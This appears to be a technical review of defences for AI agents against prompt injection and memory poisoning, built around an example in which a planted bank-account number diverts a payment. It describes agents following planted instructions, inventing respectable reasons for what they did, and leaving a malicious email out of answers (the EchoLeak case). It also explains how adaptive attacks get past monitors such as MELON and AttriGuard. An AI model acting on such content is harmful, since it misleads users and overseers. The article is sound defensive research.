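An entry takes the worst trust level among its strong parents, meaning those connected to it by an edge heavier than a threshold τ. Ouyang and Hou prove that if every edge on a path from an untrusted entry to a later one is heavier than τ, the later entry is untrusted too. The proof goes edge by edge, since each strong edge passes the untrusted level on unchanged. A single edge at or below τ stops the level from passing along that path, and an entry with no strong parent counts as trusted.

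In the paper's worked example, the judge's confidence falls with each rewriting, so the edge at step K has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1). The table applies these weights to the note about A-2, assuming the agent rewrote it four more times. The last three columns show whether the entry is still marked as untrusted.

| Step K | Entry | Edge weight | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
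| 1 | Note: Alice now uses A-2 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Summary of that week's sessions | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | List of suppliers and accounts | 0.441 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Checklist for monthly payments | 0.309 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Saved payment procedure | 0.216 | Yes | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.30, the fifth edge falls below the threshold, so the saved procedure becomes trusted and the gate would accept A-2. The paper's table covers chains of one, two, three and five steps and matches these results in every cell. The four-step row comes from the formula and only just passes at 0.30.

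The paper's introduction says a one-step measurement would suggest a threshold of up to 0.30, which is too low. In the paper's table, the label also survives one step at 0.50, and the formula allows any threshold below 0.90. A developer who tests only single summaries could therefore choose a threshold much too high for a five-step chain, which needs one below 0.216. Raising the threshold makes the system more permissive, though it is easy to assume the opposite.

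### Three ways to estimate the weights

MemLineage can get the weights in three ways. The simplest gives every entry in the context a weight of 1. The second uses another language model to judge how much each parent influenced the new text. The third reads the model's attention values, which requires access to its internals.

| Method | Extra cost | What the paper measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
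| Weight 1 for everything in context | None | All the scripted attacks; label kept at every chain length for any τ below 1 | Marks entries that owe nothing to the untrusted text |
| Second model as judge | One model call per memory | Only preset weights, with no real judge | Weights can fall along a chain, and an attacker may manipulate the judge |
| Attention values | Needs an open-weights model | Nothing yet | Unknown accuracy |

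The paper therefore does not compare the accuracy of the three methods. Its security results are for the first method, which treats memory much as the cautious labelling rule treats a whole run. That method would mark a correct note about A-1 as untrusted if the outside email was also in the context. Nobody has yet shown in this system that a judge can reduce such mistakes without missing real connections.

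Ouyang and Hou also tried to defeat their own design. The attack succeeded when the agent wrote an entry without declaring its untrusted parent and no retrieved text had been recorded. It also succeeded when the untrusted parent's weight was 0.20 and the threshold was 0.30. Stricter settings closed both gaps, but one of them, which blocks any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent, also blocked a legitimate email that the user had asked the agent to remember.

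### Fixing authority when the memory is written

Louck argues that a memory's authority to support an action should depend on write-time origin binding rather than on estimated edges. When an item enters memory, the software records its origin from the channel it arrived on, and no later rewriting can raise its authority. Louck calls defences that rely on the text or on estimated edges malleable, because an attacker can often change the text or break the edge.

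Louck's system is called TMA-NM, for Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable. Outside content in memory can inform an answer but can't support a consequential action. Anything derived from it inherits the same limit, with no threshold. TMA-NM addresses three ways of laundering a source:

- The agent summarizes outside text into its own note. The note keeps the limit of the text.
- A trusted tool repeats outside text, as when an invoice tool reads the email and returns A-2. The tool's output takes the lowest trust of whatever went into the call.
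- An attacker plants several entries that agree with one another. Repeated outside entries don't count as confirmation.

Outside information can still lead to an action, but only if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a confirmation from the bank, support the value, or if the user authorizes that exact action with a single-use token. Changing the account after the user approves the payment voids the token.

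Louck compared five kinds of defence on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering, average of the three ways |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring how trustworthy the content looks | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage, modelled on MemLineage | 0% | 47% |
| Information-flow control that assumes clean memory | 84% | 68% |
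| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

The 47% differs from MemLineage's own zeros because the two papers tested different things. Louck's version of lineage loses the derivation edge when the agent paraphrases, and then trusts the entry by default. Ouyang and Hou's main tests gave full weight to everything in the context, so summarizing didn't break the edge. In a smaller test on three models, Louck made the lineage defence refuse whenever the derivation was unclear. This stopped every attack by summary, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked, and it also refused every legitimate action with an unclear derivation.

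TMA-NM's attack success rates of zero follow almost by design, because the benchmark gave the software the correct origin for every item. Louck also checked the rules with a program that explores every reachable state of a small model of the system, 3,270 in all, and found no violation. However, when an attacker took over two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. The gate also relies on tracking which recalled value the agent used, and an agent that pieces together an account number from fragments in its context can defeat that tracking.

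Origin binding works with a memory product that rewrites its entries. Louck ran TMA-NM with Mem0, a widely used memory framework that uses a model to extract and merge facts. The attacker succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through in both cases. Mem0 could rewrite the text without losing the record of origins because that record was stored separately.

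### Memory stores that keep their sources

Many memory products need an outside record of this kind because they don't keep sources. Zhu and Wu (2026) compare their own store with ten others in *Agent Zero Memory*. By their account, Mem0 loses a fact's provenance when it updates the fact, Memobase deletes source messages after processing them, and Mastra keeps no link to a source once it has condensed its log. Zep and Supermemory do keep links to the original conversation or text.

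Agent Zero Memory records every item's kind of origin, its time of creation and a pointer to the original material. New events don't overwrite old ones, so the note about A-2 and a later correction would both remain. The system may cite only items it opened while producing an answer, and it gives no answer if it can't support a claim this way. The system scored 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, two tests of recall from long conversations.

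Those scores don't measure security. An agent using the store could cite the outside email correctly and still pay the wrong account, because a link to a source doesn't limit which decisions the agent may base on it. MEMIR, from *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026), has a similar purpose. It stores exact quotations separately from the claims a model generates from them, and every claim must keep a link to its evidence.

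*PerMIT* (2026) makes each stored memory's trust label permanent but lets the user create a trusted copy. When the user wants to rely on an untrusted entry, the software displays its exact text and, once the user confirms, saves a byte-for-byte copy labeled as trusted. The untrusted original stays in the store. A convincing message about a new bank account could still persuade the user as easily as the agent.

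### Tracing the note about A-2 back to the email

Suppose the agent now proposes to pay A-2, and the company keeps lineage records like MemLineage's along with the payment contract. The software can trace the account in four steps:

1. It takes A-2 from the account argument and finds the recalled entry that contains it, the note from three weeks ago.
2. It verifies the note's signature. The agent wrote the note, and nobody has changed it since.
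3. It reads the note's parents and finds the outside email, with a weight of 0.9.
4. It finds that the email came from outside the company. The contract accepts accounts only from the directory, so the gate rejects A-2.

Checking only the signature would have identified the agent as the source. The trace also works for the saved payment procedure at the end of the longer chain, because each entry keeps its list of parents even when a weight is too low to pass on the label. An investigator could follow these lists back to the email by hand, but at a threshold of 0.30 the gate would already have let the payment through.

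If the company has since deleted the email, the hash in the note's record can still be used to confirm that a backup copy is the right message, but not to restore the text.

Deleting the note would not remove A-2 from the agent's memory either, because the weekly summary, the supplier list, the checklist and the procedure could each bring it back. The software can find all four by following the parent lists from the note. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, counts sessions in which planted content returns through other entries separately from those in which it returns through the original entry.

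## Measuring how far a source changed the decision

The software could trace A-2 back to the outside email because the account number appeared in the payment call. Outside text can also change a payment without leaving any value in it. Suppose an email claims that Alice will stop work today unless the company settles her invoice, and the agent pays at once, skipping a review it would otherwise have requested. The payee, the account and the amount all come from permitted sources, so every argument has an acceptable label, even though the email caused the agent to pay today without a review.

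Labels can also make a source seem influential when it had no effect. An agent may read the note about A-2, disregard it and pay A-1, but the note's label will still be in the context. The label shows only that the note could have affected the action. To find out whether a source did affect it, a monitor has to change what the model reads and see whether the action changes.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

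*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking an agent why it acted is unsafe, though it would take less work, because a model that has followed planted text can also make up a respectable reason for what it did. Similarly, the EchoLeak email led Copilot to leave any mention of the email out of its answer.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured how easily an attacker can corrupt a model's citations. They planted false passages among the documents retrieved for a question and asked GPT-4o to cite the passages responsible for the wrong answer. On one set of questions, 88% of the passages it cited were planted. When the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each planted text, the figure fell to 50%.

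### Removing one source at a time

The leave-one-out test removes one source from the context and measures how much less likely the model becomes to propose the same action:

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C \ X)

Here C is the full context, Y is the proposed action, X is the source and C \ X is the context without it. A large positive Δ means the action depended on the source. A value near zero means removing the source made little or no difference, and a negative value means the source made the action less likely.

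In an invented version of the payment case, the agent has read the directory entry for A-1 but proposes to pay 480 euros to A-2. The call is 20 tokens long, and the logarithms are natural.

| Removed from the context | Probability of the same call | Δ | Δ per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | | |
| User's request | 0.001 | 6.80 | 0.340 |
| Note about A-2 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.225 |
| Invoice | 0.02 | 3.81 | 0.190 |
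| Directory entry | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.003 |

The note clearly mattered. The invoice also mattered, because without it the agent would not have the amount. The user's request mattered most, because without it the agent would have no reason to pay anyone.

The test can miss influence that has already passed into the agent's own writing. If the agent wrote "Alice's account is now A-2" while reasoning, deleting the note leaves A-2 in the context, and the note's score falls towards zero. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) reports that agents that reason before acting decide to follow a planted instruction during the reasoning, not when they read it. The paper measures this by restarting runs and sampling several continuations. A monitor should therefore run the test when the agent proposes the action, and remove both the source and any reasoning that repeats it.

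### CausalArmor's comparison with the user's request

A score alone does not tell a monitor when to step in. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare each untrusted passage with the user's request. Their system runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. It divides each Δ by the number of tokens in the proposed action, |Y|, to get a normalized score Δ̄, and flags a passage S if

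Δ̄_S > Δ̄_U − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin that the developer sets. The default is τ = 0, which flags any passage that influenced the action more than the user did. At that setting the division by length has no effect, because it shrinks both sides equally. It matters once τ is above zero, since a fixed margin would otherwise be stricter for short calls than for long ones.

The comparison works well on planted commands. Suppose an email orders a transfer to a stranger and the agent obeys. Removing the user's request barely changes the transfer, while removing the email prevents it. Kim and colleagues found this pattern across AgentDojo.

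The payment to A-2 looks different because the user did ask for a payment. In the table, the note's score of 0.225 is below the request's 0.340, so the default setting lets the payment through. A margin of 0.12 would flag the note, but a margin of 0.16 would also flag the invoice, although the user let the invoice set the amount. *Influence Is Not Authority* examines this error of mislabelling legitimate delegation.

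When CausalArmor flags a call, a second model rewrites the flagged passage and the agent decides again, rather than the call being blocked. The system also replaces the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the passage with a placeholder, so that the agent can't pick up the planted idea from it. Without this step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

The rewriting model is prompted to remove instructions and keep facts relevant to the user's request. It would probably keep "Alice now uses account A-2" as a relevant fact, even if CausalArmor flagged the note.

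Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities the formula needs. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the scores with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a stand-in for the agent's model. In their tests, stand-ins with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. They advise keeping the choice of stand-in secret or changing it regularly, because an attacker who knows it can tune attacks against it.

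They tested three attack templates on AgentDojo. The table gives the most successful template in each condition, and the running time without an attack relative to an undefended agent.

| Agent's model | Utility without attacks, undefended | Utility without attacks, CausalArmor | Highest attack success, undefended | Highest attack success, CausalArmor | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 56.3% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 1.30× |
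| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4% | 82.5% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 1.27× |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 86.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 1.22× |

The paper describes utility as close to that of an undefended agent, but the two stronger models lost six to seven percentage points.

DoomArena is a harder test, in which an attacking model follows the conversation and rewrites the shop's product database as it goes. CausalArmor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% with no defence to 3.7%, while utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

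### AttriGuard's replay with weaker commands

AttriGuard leaves the outside text in place and weakens its power to give orders. For each proposed tool call, it works as follows:

1. An auxiliary model rewrites the outside text. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences and changes orders into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens stated reasons, such as a claim that a payment is necessary to finish the task.
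2. The agent's model receives the user's request, its own past actions exactly as they happened, and the rewritten text. It then proposes its next call.
3. If the replay does not call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call. If it calls the same tool with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead.
4. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request.

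Fixing the past actions matters because two unconstrained runs of the same agent soon diverge for harmless reasons, and the monitor would count those differences as influence. The real run still uses the original text. He and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1-mini agent's utility was 61.8% when it acted on the rewritten text, compared with 70.6% when they used the rewritten text only for the check.

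In AttriGuard's own evaluation, across four models and two benchmarks, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against it. Utility fell by about 3%, token use about doubled, and running time roughly tripled. The largest drop in utility was roughly 20%, on AgentDojo's travel tasks with Llama 3.3 70B. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and each one gives the replay another chance to differ from the original for no important reason.

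Fixed attacks are a weak test, so He and colleagues also built an adaptive test from 61 AgentDojo cases. The attacker knew how the defence worked, saw which calls it blocked and had 200 attempts per case. They tested AttriGuard and the three defences that had done best against fixed attacks. Of those three, PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted instructions from outside text, resisted the adaptive attacks best.

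| Defence, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% |

With Llama 3.3 70B, the adaptive attack succeeded against AttriGuard 9.8% of the time. When the attacker had 500 attempts per case on Gemini, the attack's success rate rose to 90.2% against MELON and stayed at 6.6% (4 of 61 cases) against AttriGuard.

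Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent open a particular website. The attacker reduced the planted text to a hint that more information was available there. Opening a page is a plausible step in many tasks, so the replay proposed it too.

The note about A-2 would probably also get through, because it contains no command to weaken. Even reworded as "The text states that Alice now uses account A-2," it gives the replay the same account number. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether content is genuine when the user has delegated a decision to it. They excluded 62 of 944 attack cases from their tests because either the user let text an attacker could edit fully decide the action or the attack affected only written answers.

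### MELON's replay without the user

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposite change, keeping the outside text and replacing the user's request with a neutral prompt that normally needs no tools. If the agent still proposes a tool call, something in the outside text must have prompted it. MELON raises an alarm when the run with the user's actual request proposes a similar call.

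The method saves the calls from the masked run because the agent in the unmasked run may finish its real task before turning to the planted one. It compares only the calls, not the agent's written replies, using a numerical measure of text similarity. It raises an alarm only if a call appears in both runs, so an attack that the agent ignores in the unmasked run does not interrupt the task.

A version of MELON that added a prompt-based defence cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo to 0.32%, with utility at 68.72%. In later, less favourable tests, Kim and colleagues found that MELON cut Claude Sonnet 4's utility from 84.0% to 41.4% under AgentDojo's standard attack.

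MELON would also miss the false account number. An agent with a neutral prompt and a note about Alice's account has no reason to pay anyone, so the masked run would contain no payment to match.

CausalArmor, AttriGuard and MELON all look for outside text that takes over the agent's choice of action. But the note about A-2 changes one argument of an action the user wanted. A monitor can measure this effect by applying the leave-one-out test to the account argument alone, re-running the step without the note and checking whether the account changes. It must still check the contract to learn whether the note was allowed to change the account.

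### What the model's internals add

A developer who can read the model's internal activations can also use them as evidence. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models the same sentence either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarize, then trained classifiers on the activations to tell the two apart. In the strictest test, where formatting cues pointed the wrong way, the classifiers scored 0.924 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

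They then tested whether this signal affected what Qwen did. They took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapped the part of the activations that separates instructions from data. In layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed the choice of tool, although classifiers could already detect the signal there. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

Detecting the signal therefore shows that the model has registered some text as an instruction, but not that the instruction will affect the next call. The signal also tracks whether text counts as an instruction, not who wrote it, so it would be little help in detecting a plain false statement.

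The changes to the activations that reduced attacks in one setting, such as tool results, worked poorly in others, such as stored memories, so a developer would have to test such a monitor in each setting separately. Most of the attacks were also not designed to evade the method. For now, the main advantage of activations is that a monitor can read them without a second run, and the main drawback is that a company using a closed model can't see them.

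### When two documents give the same false account

Suppose the agent's memory now holds the old note and a saved supplier list, and both give A-2 as Alice's account. The agent looks in the directory only if its memory holds no account for the payee.

| Memories the agent can read | Account it pays |
|---|---|
| Note and supplier list | A-2 |
| Supplier list only | A-2 |
| Note only | A-2 |
| Neither | A-1 |

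Leave-one-out gives both documents a score of zero because removing either one alone doesn't change the account. Removing both does change it, which shows that they determined it together. A monitor that relied on leave-one-out would therefore miss their influence on the payment.

Joint removal finds this kind of influence, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. A context with 50 passages has 1,225 pairs and about a million billion possible subsets.

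Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, divide the credit for an outcome among everything that contributed. For passage i among n passages N, the value is

φ(i) = Σ over R ⊆ N \ {i} of [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {i}) − v(R) ]

where R is a set of the other passages and v(R) is the outcome when the model reads only those. An easier way to picture it is to add the passages one at a time in every possible order, and average how much passage i changes the outcome when it arrives.

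Let v be 1 if the agent pays A-2 and 0 if it doesn't. If the note arrives first, v goes from 0 to 1. If it arrives after the supplier list, v is already 1 and nothing changes. The note's value is the average of these two changes, 1 and 0, which is ½. By the same reasoning, the supplier list also gets ½.

Two documents that only work together would also get ½ each. Suppose the note gives A-2, a separate saved rule tells the agent to prefer the newest account on file, and the agent pays A-2 only if it has read both. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases by giving each document 1 when both are necessary and 0 when either is enough. An investigator needs to know which case it is, because deleting one document solves the problem only if both are necessary.

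*ActGuard* (2026) is another defence that masks passages to see which ones drove a tool call. It merges passages with nearly the same meaning before scoring them, because duplicates make each other's influence look too small. Merging would help if the agent had stored the same email twice, but the method might not group a short note with a long supplier list that contains the same number.

Lineage records can help with such pairs. If they show that the note and the list came from the same email, the monitor can remove everything derived from that email in a single re-run. If an attacker planted two documents separately, the monitor would still need to remove them together.

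### Tracing an output through a long context

TracLLM makes Shapley values practical for long contexts by searching in groups. By default, it looks for the five passages that contributed most to an output. It splits the context into groups, scores each group and keeps the five with the highest scores. It then halves those groups and repeats until each contains a single passage.

In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues planted the same instruction five times in documents that averaged about 11,000 words. They divided the documents into 100-word passages. A method's precision is the share of the passages it named that contained planted text.

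| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| The model cites its own sources | 0.22 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 |
| Each passage scored alone | 0.94 | 4 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 456 |
| Shapley values, 20 random orders | 0.95 | 1,876 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 |

Leave-one-out did worst because after it removed one copy, the other four could still produce the output. Any one copy was enough to produce it, so scoring each passage alone did as well as TracLLM, in about a hundredth of the time.

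Scoring each passage separately fails when planted texts depend on each other. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, one text gave a person's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to answer with that phrase. Separate scoring found 14% of the planted texts, and TracLLM found 95%. An investigator who doesn't know which kind of attack took place could start with separate scoring, which takes less compute, and run TracLLM if that finds nothing convincing.

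Wang and colleagues also tried TracLLM on the memory of a health-records agent. They gave the agent 50 stored examples, three of them planted. One type of attack succeeded 93% of the time at first, but never succeeded after they removed the five examples that TracLLM identified.

The four methods differ in the access and compute they need. The research teams measured compute on different tasks and hardware, so the last column is only a rough guide.

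| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | Removes one source at a time | Probabilities from an open stand-in model | 1.2 to 1.3 times the running time without attacks |
| AttriGuard | Weakens commands in outside text | Queries to the agent's model and an auxiliary model | About twice the tokens and three times the running time |
| MELON | Replaces the user's request | Queries to the agent's model and a text-similarity model | 2.2 to 2.3 times the running time without attacks |
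| TracLLM | Tries combinations of groups of passages | Probabilities, or only outputs if it compares their wording | 96 to 645 seconds per output |

TracLLM's computing demands make it better suited to investigating after something has gone wrong. CausalArmor needs little enough computation to run before each payment, but it shares leave-one-out's weakness. Kim and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory spread the influence across so many passages that none stands out. They expect this to be hard in practice because most attacks need one decisive sentence to trigger the action, and they suggest group tests or Shapley-style methods for the remaining cases.

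### One document that changes what several agents write

A source's influence can also be hard to see because it appears only when several agents combine their work. In a study of memory shared between agents, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe semantic norm drift, in which a document that looks like company policy changes what the agents believe the rules require.

The researchers built a system of three agents that write reports from a shared document store. One retrieves policies, another summarizes them, and the third writes the report. The attacker uploads a single document, written as a compliance policy, that leads the agents to include customer or patient identifiers forbidden by real policy. They tested 70 such documents, one at a time, among 90 genuine ones.

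Four safety classifiers checked the document at upload and at retrieval, and then the combined report. The paper's abstract reports no detections by any of them, but its detailed results show this only for AprielGuard and Granite Guardian. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the combined reports. WildGuard flagged 30% of them, along with 14% of the documents at upload. Most of the documents still passed every check.

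With the model gpt-oss-20b, the 65 documents that met the researchers' criteria for a working attack raised the share of agents' outputs containing a forbidden identifier by an average of 69 percentage points. In 59 of these cases, the agent cited the planted document as its authority in its reasoning. In the other six, the agent complied without mentioning the document, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them. A log-based forensic method identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases tested, which would lead a company to retrain the model and leave the document in place.

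Removal worked much better. The researchers deleted one stored document at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often, and re-ran all three agents after each deletion until the violation stopped. This identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 cases where they could reproduce the violation, with no false alarms in 14 clean cases. In the other three cases, the model kept adding patient identifiers after the document was deleted, because earlier reports had already filled the store with similar medical vocabulary. As with the two memories that gave A-2, removing one cause left another that was enough to produce the same result.

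An attacker could exploit this by planting several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent. Ahad and colleagues discuss this variant but did not test it. Removing one document at a time might never end the violation, and in the worst case the number of combinations to try doubles with each document added to the store.

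## Why strong influence does not show that an action was unauthorized

A monitor that treats strong influence from outside text as a sign of attack will also stop payments the user wanted. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Alice. The agent looks up her account in the company directory, as it should, finds A-1 (standing for a real account number with ten random digits) and proposes to pay it 480 euros. The leave-one-out test would show that the directory strongly influenced this payment, because the agent would be very unlikely to produce the right number without it.

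Without the directory entry, the model would have to guess the digits, and its chance of writing the same call is about one in ten billion. If that chance was 90% with the full context, the entry's score is about 23. If deleting the user's request leaves a chance of one in a thousand, the request's score is 6.8. The directory is therefore the main cause of the payment, and CausalArmor's default setting would flag it. If a thief's email had supplied ten different digits, the email would have received the same score of about 23. (The earlier example gave the model a 1% chance of writing A-2 without the note. That suits a two-character label better than a real account number.)

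CausalArmor (Kim et al.) assumes that in a run without an attack, the user's request influences a privileged action more than any outside passage does. This assumption holds when the user supplies all the details, but often fails when the agent has to look something up.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, published in August 2026, Ahad and colleagues examined 29 privileged decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. When the user had supplied the necessary value, the request had more influence than the outside text in 75.0% of decisions. When the agent had to get the value from a tool, the figure was 16.7%. Runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed gaps in the same direction, but they were smaller and could not be distinguished from zero. The sample is too small to estimate how often outside text has more influence than the request in deployed agents, but it shows that this can happen in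 ordinary tasks.

### Moving one value from the user to a tool

Natural tasks differ in many ways at once, so Ahad and colleagues built 24 matched cases in which they could change one thing at a time. There are six cases for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack.

Each case has two versions. A value the action needs, such as Alice's account number, appears in the user's request in one version and is returned by a legitimate tool in the other. The user's permission, the exact call and its intended effect stay the same. The paper calls this an authorization-equivalence audit because a monitor that tracked permission would treat both versions alike.

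The scores use probabilities from two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, which is CausalArmor's default. The audit's score is the influence of the user's request minus the influence of the outside text, so a lower score looks more like an attack. The table shows the average change when the value moved from the user to the tool.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the user's request | −0.43 | −0.53 |
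| Influence of the tool result | +0.75 | +0.48 |
| Score | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases that moved towards "attack" | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

The tool result gains influence because it now holds a value the call needs, and the request loses influence because deleting it no longer deletes that value. The moved value accounted for 99.7% of the change in the Llama scores and 96.4% of the change in the Gemma scores.

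The score measured influence correctly, since it followed the value to its new source. But a gate that flags any score below zero would have changed its decision in 20 of the 24 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, each time from allowing a legitimate action to flagging it.

Ahad and colleagues then tested an unauthorized action, in which the agent used the same kind of tool but paid Mallory instead of Alice. Compared with the authorized payment that relied on a tool, the score fell by another 0.53 on average with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The score therefore responds to a real violation, but a harmless change, getting the account number from a tool instead of the user, shifted it roughly twice as far.

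Individual cases varied around these averages. With Llama, the harmless move had the larger effect in 23 of the 24 cases, but with Gemma it did in only 14. The unauthorized payment to the wrong person scored as more suspicious than its authorized counterpart in 17 cases with Llama and 23 with Gemma, but not in the other seven Llama cases.

### What three kinds of gate did with these cases

A score has no effect until a gate turns it into a decision. Ahad and colleagues tested three gates on the matched cases: a simple threshold, a model that reads the influential text, and AttriGuard's replay. The table shows how many actions each gate flagged or blocked. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the gates.

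| Gate | Authorized actions flagged or blocked | Unauthorized actions flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at zero, Llama | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Threshold at zero, Gemma | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Threshold with no false alarms, Llama | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Threshold with no false alarms, Gemma | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| AgentWatcher, outside text agrees with the user | 4 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
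| AgentWatcher, outside text conflicts with the user | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| AttriGuard | 113 of 240 | 87 of 240 |

Tuning the threshold can reduce false alarms, but the researchers tried every threshold that could change a decision and none separated authorized from unauthorized actions. A threshold strict enough to catch most unauthorized actions also flagged most authorized ones, and a threshold with no false alarms missed 75% of the unauthorized actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma. At thresholds that flagged between 20% and 80% of the harmless cases, moving the value from the user to a tool still changed the decision in at least 14 of the 24 cases with Llama and 15 with Gemma.

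*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses influence only to choose which text a second model should read. The system finds the three stretches of outside text with the highest attention values for the proposed action, each about 210 tokens long. The second model receives these, the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules on what counts as an injection. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 22% to 1% or less, while utility without attacks fell from 73% to 71%.

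On the matched cases, AgentWatcher separated authorized from unauthorized actions fairly well when the outside text agreed with the user. When the text conflicted with the user's request, AgentWatcher flagged every action, including payments that were still going to the right person.

The prompt probably explains much of this. It tells the second model to report any injected text it finds, even if the agent's action correctly completes the user's task. An email ordering a payment to Mallory can therefore stop a payment to Alice. Flagging the email is reasonable, and a cautious company may accept the blocked payment. But an attacker who only wants to delay payments might then succeed just by sending a suspicious email. The researchers did not test that attack from start to finish.

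In the version Ahad and colleagues tested, a flag cancels the pending call and also deletes earlier tool results, which in Alice's case would include the directory entry. On 200 inputs containing a standard AgentDojo attack, AgentWatcher reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 16% to zero, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 60% to 28%. The much smaller utility loss in AgentWatcher's own evaluation was measured on inputs without attacks.

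Two of AgentWatcher's examples show why the second model needs better information about sources. In one, a user wants to buy a set of pencils, and the agent is about to verify a one-time code at checkout. The user's mailbox also contains a harmless email from a friend, Alice, who asks for a light bulb and gives the login for her own shopping account. The second model flagged this email. Wang and colleagues concede that such a request can be inherently hard to distinguish from an attack without knowing how much to trust its source.

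The other example is one of the rules, which treats instructions as harmless if they come from a source the user named, such as an email from Alice. In the payment case, the user named Alice's invoice but let it determine only the amount. If the invoice also asked for payment to a new account, this rule could treat that request as harmless. Permission has to apply to each argument separately, as it does in a PACT contract.

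AttriGuard's replay blocked 47.1% of the authorized calls and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. The difference is 10.8 percentage points in the wrong direction, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 36.3 points more for authorized calls to 14.6 points more for unauthorized calls, so the data do not show that AttriGuard blocks either kind more often. The route each call took explains more than the totals do.

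| What happened to the call | Authorized | Unauthorized |
|---|---|---|
| The replay made the same call, so it passed without review | 70 | 138 |
| The arguments differed, so a model reviewed it | 169 | 101 |
| The reviewing model blocked it | 112 (66% of those reviewed) | 86 (85% of those reviewed) |

The reviewing model was rightly stricter with unauthorized calls, but more than half of them never reached it because the replay with weakened commands had produced exactly the same call. AttriGuard treats the replay as its standard of safe behaviour, and its prompt for the reviewing model describes anything the replay did as benign "by definition". If the replay also pays Mallory, AttriGuard does not send the payment for review.

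Ahad and colleagues could not determine why the replay matched the unauthorized calls so often. One possible reason is that AttriGuard's rewriting removes orders but keeps facts such as account numbers, so the replay can still read the wrong account number.

### How much the audit proves against these defences

Unauthorized actions scored worse on average with both models, so the audit does not show that influence scores are useless. It also does not estimate how often a deployed agent's work would be interrupted, because the researchers constructed the 24 cases to isolate one change. They supplied the unauthorized actions instead of waiting for an agent to choose them, so AttriGuard's 36.3% is not its detection rate in normal use. In the same study's live runs, unauthorized outcomes were rarer with AttriGuard switched on.

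The evidence against CausalArmor is also indirect. Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published formula because the developers had not released the code they needed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the rebuilt version completed 51.5% of harmless tasks and let 3.4% of attacks succeed. For the original, Kim and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.29% across the models and attacks they tested. The rebuilt version behaves broadly like the original but lets more attacks through, and some of its errors could come from the reconstruction.

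When CausalArmor raises a flag, it rewrites the flagged passage instead of blocking the call. In a separate check on 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt version flagged 18 and rewrote 53 of 96 tool results, which took about 2.4 seconds per flagged decision. If the rewriting keeps Alice's account number, the payment still goes through after a delay. This may be why CausalArmor lost so little utility in its own tests even though its score flags legitimate lookups.

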